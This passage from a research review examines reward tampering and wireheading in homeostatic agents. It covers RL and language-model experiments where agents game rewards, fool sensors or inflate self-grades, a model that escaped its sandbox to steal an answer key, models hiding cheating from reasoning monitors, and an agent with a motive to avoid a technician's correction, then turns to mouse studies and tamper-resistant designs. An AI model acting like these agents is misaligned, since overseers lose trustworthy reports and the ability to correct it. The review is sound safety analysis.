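Other researchers have let agents control a signal that affects their reward, but those agents had no needs to regulate. Their experiments cover situations that Metoyer's did not, including sensors that an agent can fool and language models that grade their own work. How far each result applies to a homeostatic agent depends largely on whether the same trick keeps earning reward, which it does not under the drive-reduction reward.

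### Rewards on demand

A curiosity-driven agent earns reward when it fails to predict what happens next. Like a homeostatic reward, this reward originates inside the agent. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested what happens when such an agent can produce surprises for itself.

Burda and colleagues used a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained with PPO, which Metoyer also used, never found the goal without curiosity. With curiosity, they typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after long training. The experiment was too small to give a reliable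 failure rate.

This "noisy TV" stays rewarding because practice doesn't make it predictable. One form of the curiosity reward is −ln p, where p is the probability that the agent had assigned to what it then saw. If there are ten equally likely channels, even a perfect predictor assigns each a probability of 0.1, so every press is worth about 2.3, forever. (The agents in the maze used squared prediction error, which has the same weakness.)

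One of the curiosity methods in the maze was supposed to resist such traps, because it ignores anything the agent can't affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that it failed because a remote control let the agent affect the TV. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) made the TV even easier to reach by letting the agent carry it and watch it at any time. The agents using the two curiosity methods in that test were both drawn mainly to the TV, but one was drawn less strongly and did much better at the task.

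Like Metoyer's reset button, the TV offers an immediate reward for one action and draws the agent away from a distant goal. But the agent falsifies nothing, since the pictures are unpredictable, and watching them never satiates it. A noisy TV could also satisfy Metoyer's explore need, which falls when the agent sees a new view, but the reward would stop once the need reached zero. This is an inference from the reward formula, and nobody has tested it.

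Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, modelled wireheading on drug addiction in the video game Snake, where the player steers a snake that grows with each seed it eats, and the game ends when the snake hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" that gives more points than a seed but also makes the snake grow more. On their 8 × 8 grid, a seed gave 20 points and one unit of length, while the strongest drug gave 120 points and eight units. The snake starts at length 4, leaving 60 cells to grow into. Growing into them by eating only seeds would earn 1,200 points, compared with at most 900 from eating only drugs.

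The researchers trained a simple learning algorithm 20 times in each version of the game. Agents scored highest when the drug had no effect. When it did have an effect, they settled at lower scores and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, though the difference was not significant.

Addiction is a strong word for this behaviour. By the paper's formula, a drug on this grid is certain to cause addiction only if it gives more than 55 times as many points as a seed, and the strongest drug gave 6 times as many. The learner also discounted future points with γ = 0.9. If a seed takes about five steps to reach, an endless supply of seeds is worth about 49 points to it, far less than the 120 points from a single drug. An agent that prefers the drug may therefore be maximising its discounted reward correctly. Taking the drug also isn't tampering, because the game sets the points and the agent can't change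 them. The drug is closer to the very tasty food in Keramati and Gutkin's model than to a falsified gauge.

In the more recent *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text for language models. In one of these worlds, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but the whisky then makes most of its moves random and keeps it from reaching the goal. All four models tested scored close to the maximum. However, the harm from the whisky lowers the same reward within a few steps, which would not happen if a battery were draining behind a frozen gauge.

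### Fooling a sensor

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026), a cleaning robot can fool the sensor that determines its reward. The robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up one piece of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, including those covered by a rug.

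The training reward is the change in this count from one step to the next, plus a shaping term to guide the robot. This is very similar to a drive-reduction reward in which the drive is the number of visibly dirty cells, starting at 4 with a set-point of 0. The robot earns 1 for each cell that stops looking dirty, so it can never earn more than 4 in total from the sensor, however it does this.

This limit did not prevent tampering. After 500 training episodes, the robot covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none to the bin. The sensor count rose from 20 to 23 out of a possible 24, although the room was no cleaner in the sense Osei intended. A third piece must also have disappeared from view, presumably because the robot picked it up and never delivered it, but Osei's separate tally for this run includes only two pieces, so the figures don't quite agree. The robot gains nothing by delivering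 dirt, because the count already rises when it picks the dirt up. Osei also trained a robot with a penalty for covering dirt and examples of honest cleaning, and it delivered two pieces and covered none.

Osei's experiment comes closest of these to sensor falsification under a drive-reduction reward. It supports the earlier calculation that a cap on total reward limits the gain from tampering without removing the incentive. But the result comes from a single layout, and unlike a need, dirt doesn't return and can't disable the robot.

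Çağatan and Zhao tested language models on a similar problem. In the Tomato Watering world, the agent should water tomato plants, but a bucket can make every plant look watered. The environment records an observed reward, based on how the plants look, and a hidden reward, based on how many the agent has really watered. The four models, all from 2025, had no training on the task.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
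|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Three of the models got more reward than their watering earned. The fourth model's reward matched its watering, and it watered best, though it reached only a third of the maximum.

These gaps don't show that the models intended to tamper. The prompts described the grid and the available actions but not the goal or the reward, so a model could have used the bucket without knowing what it did. None of the models came near 55, whereas a determined tamperer would have. Good scores can also be accidental. In another of the worlds, a model appeared to accept being switched off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off-switch for an object to collect.

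### When a model's own grade is its reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) removed the sensor and let a language model write its own score. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: doing single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. An external measure scored every answer between 0 and 1. For summaries, this was ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary.

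The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, the model answered and received the external score as its reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, it answered, graded its answer from 0 to 1, and received that grade as its reward. In the "honest" condition, it also graded itself, with the same prompt, but its reward was the external score. Any difference between the last two conditions should therefore come from rewarding the grade rather than from asking for it.

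Training lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, a simple early method that makes an output more likely when its reward is above the recent average. On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition quickly rose to about 0.95, while the external score stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and external score were both about 0.20.

Africa and Ting measure "grade inflation" as the average grade minus the average external score.

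| Task | Grade sets the reward | Grade recorded but not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | about 0.92 | about 0.55 |
| Film reviews | about 0.20 | near zero or negative |

Recording the grade without rewarding it removed the inflation on film reviews and arithmetic, but only part of it on summaries. The remaining inflation of 0.55 can't be wireheading, since the model got no reward for a higher grade. Africa and Ting attribute it to overconfidence, which was small or absent on the tasks with clear right answers.

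On summaries, rewarding the grade raised inflation by 0.37. Part of this increase comes from worse summaries, because inflation rises when either the grades go up or the answers get worse. If models in the honest condition summarized about as well as the control, worse summaries account for roughly 0.15 of the increase and higher grades for the rest.

Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage wireheading, because a model that expects a poor score has more to gain from a guaranteed high grade. A simpler possibility is that the models wireheaded just as thoroughly on film reviews, but their higher accuracy there limited the inflation. A model that always awards itself a 1 has an inflation of 1 minus its external score, so if it classifies four out of five reviews correctly, its inflation is exactly 0.20.

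The low scores on summaries also need careful interpretation, because nothing in the selfgrade condition rewards a good answer. Training reinforces the answer and the grade together, so when the model gives a bad summary a high grade, both become more likely. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat the task and the grade as separate sources of reward, but correct sums earned no reward in this condition. It is more likely that Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and kept the skill through training.

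This differs from Metoyer's experiment, in which agents kept receiving a task reward and most failed anyway. Metoyer's agents also had to use a step for each press, whereas a self-grading model answers and grades in the same round, so it loses nothing by working honestly.

Africa and Ting also prove that an ideal agent would tamper under these conditions. Suppose that tampering always yields the maximum reward of 1, that it is always possible, and that an honest action yields at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1. An agent that acts honestly once and tampers ever after loses at least

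$$1 - r_{\text{task}}$$

compared with an agent that tampers from the start. The loss is positive for every discount factor below 1, so honesty is never the best choice. If honest summaries earn 0.20, each one means giving up 0.80.

The proof also applies to an imbalance penalty. A self-grade can be treated as a gauge with a set-point of 1, so a reward of $g$ equals 1 minus a penalty of $1 - g$ for falling short. Because the model writes the reading itself, it can avoid the penalty in every round. Under the drive-reduction reward, tampering doesn't yield the maximum at every step, so the proof doesn't apply. If Africa and Ting had rewarded the change in grade from one round to the next, a model starting from a grade of 0 could have earned at most 1 over the 500 rounds. How a language model would learn under that rule is unknown.

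Africa and Ting warn that their results may not hold for larger models. A model that understands its situation might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether a company deploys it.

### What training on a faulty reward teaches

Çağatan and Zhao also trained models on four of their gridworlds, but not on Tomato Watering. They used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem and favours those that score above the group's average. Metoyer suspects that this kind of normalization could cause a language model to neglect a rare task reward.

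In their Boat Race world, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, and it earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step on and off a single arrow instead. Their observed reward rose to about 22, but their hidden reward, which depends on progress around the track, ended near 0 out of a possible 50 or so. The models showed no such gap before training.

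This is farming, not tampering, because the models really do cross the arrow. Metoyer's agents failed differently, in that their behavior stayed nearly random, while the language models were competent from the start, settled on the first trick that earned reward and never tried a full lap. In two of the other worlds, Çağatan and Zhao gave the models more precise feedback on individual steps. This didn't help, because feedback can't reinforce a strategy that the model never tries.

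Results from another of their worlds support the earlier argument about death and penalties. The agent loses 1 point per step, and the episode ends if it steps into water. Most of the trained models learned to head straight for the water. They seem to have misidentified it as the goal, and training reinforced the error because an agent loses fewer points in a short episode than in a long, unsuccessful search.

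None of this involves changing the reward function itself. In the best-known experiment on such changes, Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models in 2024 on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. According to a review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in a new environment in less than 1% of trials, without any training in doing so. Neither retraining them to stop exploiting the easier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. The finding is real, according to the review, but the series of tasks was artificial, so it remains unclear what models do under natural conditions.

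Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic have since come closer to natural conditions. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they trained a large model on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew to be exploitable. They regard this as a plausible stand-in for a real training run without serious efforts to prevent cheating. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In simulated security tests, it also broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to steal an answer key. The model never carried out such attacks before this training.

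Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in any test that lacked a clear grader or a misbehaviour that would be rewarded. That could matter for homeostatic agents, since an agent rewarded for internal balance has a grader at every step. Qi and colleagues also found no evidence of self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the current episode. Theory predicts that an ideal reward maximiser would have a long-term motive to protect a tampered reward channel, but Hacker-Opus did not show one.

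Other evidence from 2026 suggests that many models are willing to exploit a grader. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 leading models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, including altering the functions that evaluate the work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the AI risk research institute MIRI, cites Thaman's finding that 72% of the episodes with cheating contained an explicit rationale for it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it has tested for cheating attempted it, and that models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. Monitoring an agent's reasoning for signs of a falsified gauge would therefore probably miss some cases.

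Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks. In all of these studies, however, someone else's test determines success, and the model has no condition of its own to misreport.

### Language-model agents with stored needs

Some language-model agents have simulated needs, mostly because researchers want them to behave like people or animals. The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) live on a grid, lose one unit of energy per turn and die when they have none left. Each agent also writes a short note every turn, which it receives on the next turn as its memory. An agent could falsely write that it has plenty of energy, but the environment calculates the energy separately and includes the true figure in every prompt, so the note would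 change neither the energy nor the figure.

*Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (Yan, Piao and colleagues, 2025) gives agents more influence over their needs. Hunger and fatigue follow a fixed formula, rising by a set amount at each step and falling by the amount that the agent's last action satisfied. For needs such as safety and company, the language model estimates how much each event has changed the need. An agent could therefore satisfy its need for company by judging that a brief greeting was enough. This would be artificial satiation, and it would not require access to protected memory.

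*Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also describes agents guided by needs, in a simulation of eight inhabitants of a small town. Each agent compares the urgency of its tasks, needs and emotions, and eats first if its fullness is low.

There is no known documented case of a language-model agent tampering with a stored need of this kind. This is only weak evidence that such agents are safe, because agents in these systems have little incentive to tamper. Yan and colleagues compared their agents' behaviour with records of real people's movements, and Dong and colleagues had evaluators rate how natural their agents seemed. Neither group describes training the model to lower its needs.

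A direct test would be to train an agent like Yan's with a reward each time it judges that one of its needs has fallen. By analogy with the self-grading experiment, it should learn to exaggerate how satisfying events are. No experiment with a language model has yet combined self-judged needs with a drive-reduction reward, so the cheating rates in these studies can't be used to estimate how often an agent would falsify its own hunger.

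## What animals do when a need can be switched off directly

No published experiment lets a machine falsify the reading of a real physical need, but biologists have done something close to it with mice. They can change a mouse's hunger or thirst signal without changing its stores of energy or water, and give the mouse a lever that controls the signal. Mice work hard to stop an artificial thirst signal, but experimenters have failed to train them to switch off hunger, even when the mice are short of food.

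Most of the hunger experiments use AgRP neurons, a small group of cells at the base of the brain that become more active when an animal lacks energy. Researchers can make these cells sensitive to light and switch them on or off through an optical fibre, or silence them with a drug that acts only on an engineered receptor. Switching the cells on makes a well-fed mouse eat eagerly, and switching them off makes a hungry mouse eat less. Silencing them in a hungry mouse is therefore a biological counterpart of sensor falsification, because it removes the signal for food while the mouse still needs it.

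### Hungry mice and the off switch

Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, tested whether mice like this false relief. They kept mice at 85–90% of their normal weight and offered them two calorie-free gels, one orange and one strawberry, in separate half-hour sessions over four days. They silenced each mouse's AgRP neurons during the sessions with the flavour it liked less. The mice came to like that flavour more, and the change was largest in the mice whose appetite fell most when the neurons were silenced.

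The same thing happened with places. Hungry mice spent half an hour a day on one side of a chamber with their AgRP neurons silenced and half an hour on the other side with the neurons working normally. Neither side had food. After five days, the mice preferred the side where they had felt less hungry. Mice that had eaten freely before each session showed no preference.

However, when Betley and colleagues gave food-restricted mice a port that silenced their AgRP neurons for 60 seconds with each nose poke, the mice did not learn to use it. Fed mice also did not learn to poke or press for a 20-second break from forced stimulation of these neurons. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) confirmed this second result in six mice using a lever, in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*.

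The nose-poke test is the closest of these to interoceptive tampering, because the need was real and the mouse controlled the false relief. But the training failed, which is weaker evidence than a success would be, because the mice may not have wanted the relief enough to work for it, or may never have connected it with the port.

### Pressing a lever to become hungrier

Chen and colleagues then reversed the lever's effect, so that each press switched the AgRP neurons on for five seconds. Six well-fed mice had three nights to learn this, with food always available. In later tests they pressed repeatedly, ate, and pressed again. They ate 1.5 g per session, compared with 0.39 g when the lever was disconnected.

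These mice kept pressing even in tests without food. But another six mice, which had learned about the lever when no food was present, pressed no more than control mice whose neurons did not respond to light. Chen and colleagues conclude that activity in these neurons makes food more rewarding but is not rewarding in itself, and that the first group had learned to associate the lever with this effect.

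An agent with the drive-reduction reward would gain nothing from pressing this lever. The mice behave more like the robot that receives a reward for every fall in drive and no penalty for a rise. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to doubt that the drive formula describes how hunger motivates mice.

Betley and colleagues also studied a hunger signal that food could not turn off. They trained mice to press a lever for pellets, and each pellet took seven more presses than the last. They then let the mice eat freely between sessions and stimulated their AgRP neurons for two hours a day. At first, the well-fed mice pressed about as much as hungry ones. Over 15 daily sessions, their pressing fell almost to the level of unstimulated mice, although they still ate as much as before when they did not have to press for food.

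The likely reason is that eating no longer brought relief, because the laser kept the signal high. Similarly, a robot with its gauge stuck on "empty" would get no drive-reduction reward from charging. So a false reading that exaggerates a need can still weaken the motive to meet it.

### Mice will work to stop thirst

Thirst gave the opposite result. In *The Forebrain Thirst Circuit Drives Drinking through Negative Reinforcement*, Leib, Zimmerman and colleagues (2017) used a laser to stimulate thirst neurons in three connected regions near the front of the mouse brain. The laser stayed on unless the mouse pressed a lever, which turned it off for ten seconds. A second lever did nothing.

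The mice learned to press the working lever whichever of the three regions the laser targeted. They pressed it about 850 times on average when the laser targeted the median preoptic nucleus, compared with 169 and 134 times for the other two regions, which send signals to that nucleus. Leib and colleagues note that a separate study, published while theirs was under review, also found that stimulating thirst neurons in the median preoptic nucleus was unpleasant enough that mice would work to stop it.

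| What one press or poke did | Condition of the mice | Did they learn to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paused a forced hunger signal for 20 seconds | Fed | No |
| Silenced the mouse's own hunger neurons for 60 seconds | Short of food | No |
| Switched hunger neurons on for 5 seconds | Fed, trained with food present | Yes |
| Switched hunger neurons on for 5 seconds | Fed, trained without food | No |
| Paused a forced thirst signal for 10 seconds | Not deprived of water | Yes |

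The thirst result shows that an animal will switch off a need signal directly, without doing anything about the need. It doesn't quite show tampering, because the laser had created the thirst. Pressing removed a false signal and made the mouse's reading of its need more accurate. A closer test would give a water-deprived mouse a lever that silences its thirst neurons.

The mice may also have been escaping something besides thirst, since the stimulation raised their blood pressure. Leib and colleagues separately stimulated the connections from the median preoptic nucleus to three other parts of the brain. All three made mice drink, but mice avoided only the two that also raised blood pressure. None of the three was unpleasant enough to make mice press a lever to stop it.

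### Why hunger and thirst may differ

Leib and colleagues explain the difference by what the neurons do during normal eating and drinking. Thirst neurons become a little less active with each lick of water until the animal stops drinking, so every lick brings some relief. AgRP neurons fall almost silent as soon as the mouse detects food, before it eats. Because their activity has already dropped, a further drop can't reward each bite.

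The timing of stimulation may also matter. Chen and colleagues stimulated AgRP neurons in fed mice for an hour, then switched off the laser before providing food. The mice ate nearly as much as they did after a night without food. One minute of stimulation raised intake from 0.14 g to 0.34 g, and the effect grew with longer stimulation up to about 30 minutes. The effect was only slightly weaker when food arrived half an hour after the laser stopped. Stimulating thirst neurons for an hour in the same way had no effect on later drinking.

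Some other part of the brain therefore seems to store hunger after the AgRP neurons stop firing. If so, briefly silencing them would bring little relief. Suppose the stored hunger fades as fast as it builds up, and reaches 95% of its final level in 30 minutes. A 20-second pause would then lower it by roughly 3%, and a 60-second pause by roughly 10%. The real figures are probably smaller, because the stored hunger fades slowly. A mouse would have to press many times before it noticed any benefit, which makes it hard to learn that pressing relieves hunger.

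This would also explain why mice learned to prefer flavours and places that Betley and colleagues had paired with silencing, since those sessions lasted half an hour. No experiment has tested it by giving hungry mice a lever whose effect lasts much longer. If this explanation is correct, the mice ignored the switch because relief came too slowly, and a hungry animal might well use a faster one.

### A forecast that the gut has to confirm

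The early drop in AgRP neurons' activity amounts to a forecast that food is coming. Betley and colleagues recorded 110 of these neurons in hungry mice and found that 106 became less active when the mice received a food pellet. Activity fell nearly as much when the mice could see a pellet but not reach it. A wooden block also reduced activity, but it recovered soon after the mouse touched the block.

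According to Reed, Reichenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, keeping AgRP neurons quiet takes feedback from the gut and the neurons' own sensing of the body's energy state, in addition to the sight or taste of food. For example, when mice eat flavoured gels they have tried before, only gels with calories keep the neurons quiet. The senses thus provide a quick estimate of whether hunger has been satisfied, and digestion later confirms or corrects it.

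Thirst also eases tens of minutes before the water an animal drinks reaches its bloodstream (Ryan, 2018, *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation*), yet animals drink about as much as they need. In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) separated the brain's estimate of incoming water from actual absorption by using "sham drinking", in which an animal drinks but absorbs none of the water. Thirst neurons still quietened in proportion to the amount drunk and stayed quiet for tens of minutes. The water had to pass through the mouth to have this effect, since licking or swallowing alone did not quieten the neurons.

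The effect faded when the animals repeated the sham drinking. They had evidently learned from experience how much relief a mouthful of water brings, and they revised that estimate when the relief did not come. This kind of check is slow because it takes repeated failures, and each false drink relieves thirst for a while. How much it would help a machine that compares a gauge with later evidence depends on how much harm the machine could suffer in the meantime.

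Keramati and Gutkin build this quick estimate into the reward, which is why saccharin can fool the animal in their model. With $\hat{k}$ as the estimated effect of the food or water, the reward is

$$r = D(h) - D(h + \hat{k})$$

This formula gives different results for water that an animal drinks and water that a tube delivers to its stomach. Suppose an animal is 0.5 below its set-point for water, so its drive is 0.25, and it receives exactly the amount it needs. The table also includes sham drinking by an animal that has not yet learned to discount it. The figures come from the formula, assuming that water which bypasses the mouth has an estimated effect of zero.

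| How the water arrives | Estimated effect | Real effect | Reward | Remaining deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By mouth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| By tube to the stomach | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| By mouth, but not absorbed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

By this reasoning, an animal should readily learn to work for water in its mouth but have little reason to work for the same water in its stomach, although both meet the need. The assumption of zero is too strict for a real animal, because the gut also sends signals. But the table shows that an agent rewarded according to an estimate can ignore real relief as well as pursue false relief.

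The two-stage check can expose a wooden block or water that never reaches the blood, because later evidence contradicts what the animal first sensed, but it can't correct interference with the neurons themselves. Reed and colleagues used light to silence AgRP neurons in fasted mice while they were in a particular place with no food. When the same mice were later well fed, they ate more in that place than in another familiar one.

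Those mice had never found food there during training. The false drop in hunger had apparently taught them to treat it as a good place to eat. For a learning agent, tampering could similarly do harm that outlasts the false reading, because the agent would learn the wrong lesson about whatever it was doing at the time.

### Cocaine and the moving set-point

In the model by Keramati and colleagues, cocaine works something like the reset button in Metoyer's experiment, because a dose quickly corrects an internal deficit without any of the events that would normally correct it. Unlike the reset button, cocaine also raises the set-point.

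This can produce addiction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each dose raises the set-point by 0.02 and that the set-point can fall by up to 0.1 between daily sessions. If a rat takes five doses a day, its set-point rises by 0.1 and returns to normal before the next session. If it takes 30 doses, its set-point rises by 0.6 and is still 0.5 above normal the next day. The rat then needs more cocaine to reach the set-point, and the extra doses raise the set-point further.

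Keramati and colleagues report that the model reproduces relapse, the craving that a single dose can trigger, and individual differences in response to larger doses, as well as the escalation seen in rats with six hours of access a day. It also accounts for the loss of one type of dopamine receptor in people with addictions. They tested some of its new predictions about how rats take cocaine, and the results agreed. These results support the model more strongly than a fit to known data would, although nobody can observe the set-point directly.

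By contrast, the self-stimulating rats of Olds and Milner pressed a lever for an electric current that relieved no known need, so they had no deficit to correct and no set-point at which to stop. Leib and colleagues point out that electrically stimulating one such rewarding area, the lateral hypothalamus, also makes animals eat. This was a problem for the theory that animals eat to escape an unpleasant drive, because they should then have avoided stimulation that made them hungry.

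Researchers later used the same kind of stimulation to measure how cocaine affects the reward threshold, the weakest current that a rat will work for. The threshold rises as the rat becomes less sensitive to reward. According to the review *The dark side of emotion*, it climbed from session to session in rats that could take cocaine for six hours a day, but not in rats limited to one hour. It rose before the rats increased their intake and did not return to normal between sessions. A rising set-point would produce this pattern, but so would a general loss of sensitivity to reward.

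Rival explanations don't involve a change in set-point. *Addiction as a computational process gone awry* (2004) starts from the theory that dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets. Normally this difference shrinks to zero as the animal learns what to expect. In the model, a drug adds dopamine that no expectation can cancel, so the animal's estimate of the drug's value keeps rising. This is closer to wireheading in standard reinforcement learning, because the drug interferes with the reward signal rather than with a need. By itself, the added dopamine doesn't explain why rats with an hour of access keep their intake steady, whereas a set-point that recovers between sessions does.

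More recently, Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*, studied a genetically diverse population of rats. They attribute escalation to incentive salience, the pull that a drug and the cues around it exert on an animal, and found that tolerance did not drive escalation. This is evidence against the set-point model, in which a kind of tolerance causes escalation. It is not decisive, because the experiment used video tracking of the rats' movements, and a drug's effect on movement need not change in step with an internal target.

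### Limits of the comparison with machines

Mice evolved without any way to control their own AgRP neurons directly, so there was no selection pressure to protect those neurons from tampering. Hungry mice therefore probably fail to use the off switch because of how the hunger circuit happens to work, and not because they evolved a defence that engineers could copy. The two-stage check is more likely to be an adaptation, since animals do meet food that looks better than it is.

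The mouse experiments were also brief. The pauses that mice could earn lasted between 10 and 60 seconds, and sessions lasted two hours at most for hunger and a single night for thirst. None let a hungry mouse keep its hunger switched off for days, so they don't show whether it would starve or whether some other signal would eventually make it eat. The cocaine experiments in rats lasted much longer, but cocaine has many effects on the brain besides the one in the model.

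A mouse also doesn't know that it has AgRP neurons, so it has to discover the switch by trial and error. An artificial agent that could read its own code might work out that it had to silence a signal for half an hour to benefit, and then do so. The delay may have stopped hungry mice from learning to use the switch, but it would offer little protection against an agent that could plan around it.

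## Designs that remove the incentive to tamper

Even if an agent can change its own gauge and set-point, a designer can remove its reason to do so by changing how it evaluates its plans. In the designs researchers have proposed, the agent judges the whole future by its present goal, is rewarded for what it believes instead of what its sensors report, or learns what its designer intended. These designs were proposed for reward in general. This section extends them to set-points and battery gauges, so the battery examples below are calculations or inferences, not experimental results.

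### Judging the future by today's target

Everitt and colleagues call the first design current-reward-function optimization, and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. When the agent makes a plan, it imagines the states the plan would lead to and scores all of them with the reward function it has now. For a homeostatic agent that makes its plan at step $k$, the reward at each later step $t$ is

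$$r_t^{(k)} = (h^*_k - h_t)^2 - (h^*_k - h_{t+1})^2$$

The present set-point $h^*_k$ appears in both terms, and no later set-point appears at all. (The earlier-target rule looks similar, but it switches to a new target whenever the set-point moves.)

The robot has a charge of 0.3 and a set-point of 0.8. Lowering the set-point to 0.3 earns nothing, because the charge is still 0.5 short of today's target of 0.8. If the robot then lets the battery run flat, the plan loses 0.39 before discounting. Charging still earns 0.25, so the robot charges.

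The design also stops an agent from earning reward by moving its target and its state back and forth. It measures reward against the starting target of 0, so moving the state to 1 loses 1 and moving it back regains 1. Without discounting, these cancel. With γ = 0.9, the total is about −0.17 per round because the loss comes first.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that if an agent judges each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment, its best policy is to adopt a goal that every situation satisfies. The paper gives the example of a chess program that uses a bug in its text interface to install a goal that always scores 1. A robot penalized for deviating from its battery set-point could do the same by lowering the set-point as the battery drains. An agent that judges the change by its present goal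 rejects it, because it would then play worse chess or stop charging.

This works without penalizing self-modification, so the agent can make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code. But it protects only the target, so the agent can still earn 0.25 by freezing its gauge at 0.8, which matches today's set-point.

### When the agent foresees a change of aim

An agent that always plans with its present set-point will change its plans when the set-point changes. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take this into account from agents that ignore it.

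Suppose the battery is at 0.8 and a technician is about to lower the target from 0.8 to 0.6. A robot that foresees the change predicts that it will later hold its charge at 0.6, which is a drive of 0.04 measured against the current target. Under the imbalance penalty, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, a lasting drive of 0.04 adds up to a total penalty of about 4. Under the drive-reduction reward, the robot loses at most 0.04, once. Both designs give it a reason to avoid the technician, but the reason is about a hundred times stronger under the penalty.

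The other kind of robot plans as if it will pursue 0.8 forever. The technician's change doesn't affect the value of any plan, so the robot has no reason to resist it. Once the target changes, the robot plans with 0.6. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, where the reward function starts out wrong, the best policy for an agent that foresees the correction is to avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. An agent that ignores the correction when planning lets the user make it, then collects diamonds as intended.

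A drawback of ignoring the change is that the robot also has no reason to protect its set-point from accidents. In the 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may do so by chance, with bad results. A robot in perfect balance might set its target to 0.1 because that plan ties with leaving the target alone. In a related proof, Hibbard lets an agent modify itself only if the change strictly increases the value it expects, so the robot would leave its set-point alone in a tie.

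Whether an agent takes later changes into account may depend on its learning algorithm as well as the designer's wishes. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the actions it will actually take next, naturally do so. Q-learning, which assumes that the best action will follow, may ignore later changes.

Foresight also conflicts with allostasis. Suppose the robot's target rises from 0.8 to 0.95 every evening before a long night shift. At noon, a foreseeing robot judges the evening's charge by its current target of 0.8, so it has a reason to block the rise. The designer can avoid this by making the timetable part of the reward function, so that the rule the robot uses at noon already includes the evening target. This works if the robot can't influence the clock. But if the target depends on a signal the robot can influence,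 like the stress signal in Khan's model, the robot can again manipulate that signal to get an easier target.

### Assumptions that a body can break

Everitt and colleagues' results depend on assumptions about the reward function that a robot's body can violate. One is that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A set-point that also controls a heater is not private, because it affects the world through the heater as well.

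Suppose the robot keeps its battery warm in a room at 5 °C, with a target of 25 °C. The heater reads the same stored target and supplies heat in proportion to the gap between the target and the battery's temperature. For each degree of that gap, it supplies four times as much heat as the battery loses for each degree above room temperature. The battery settles at 21 °C, which is 4 degrees below the target and 16 degrees above the room, because the heater then supplies as much heat as the battery loses. For the battery to reach 25 °C, the stored target has to be 30 °C.

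A robot that plans with its current target therefore has a good reason to change the stored value to 30. But 30 then becomes its target, and reaching 30 takes a stored value of about 36. Each correction requires another, until the heater reaches its limit or the battery overheats. Only a robot that foresees its later aims would have a reason not to start. The designer can remove the problem by storing separate numbers for the heater and the reward.

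A second assumption is that the reward is state-based, meaning that the score for a future moment can depend on the charge at that moment but not on the set-point the agent has by then. A bonus for keeping the set-point steady would violate this assumption, as does the own-target rule.

The foreseeing variant also requires a set-point that carries no information about how the world will behave. If technicians lower the set-point only on worn batteries, its value reveals the battery's condition. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might then alter its reward function to learn something from the user's reaction. The robot would then have a reason to change its set-point even though the change earns no reward directly.

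### Rewarding the believed charge

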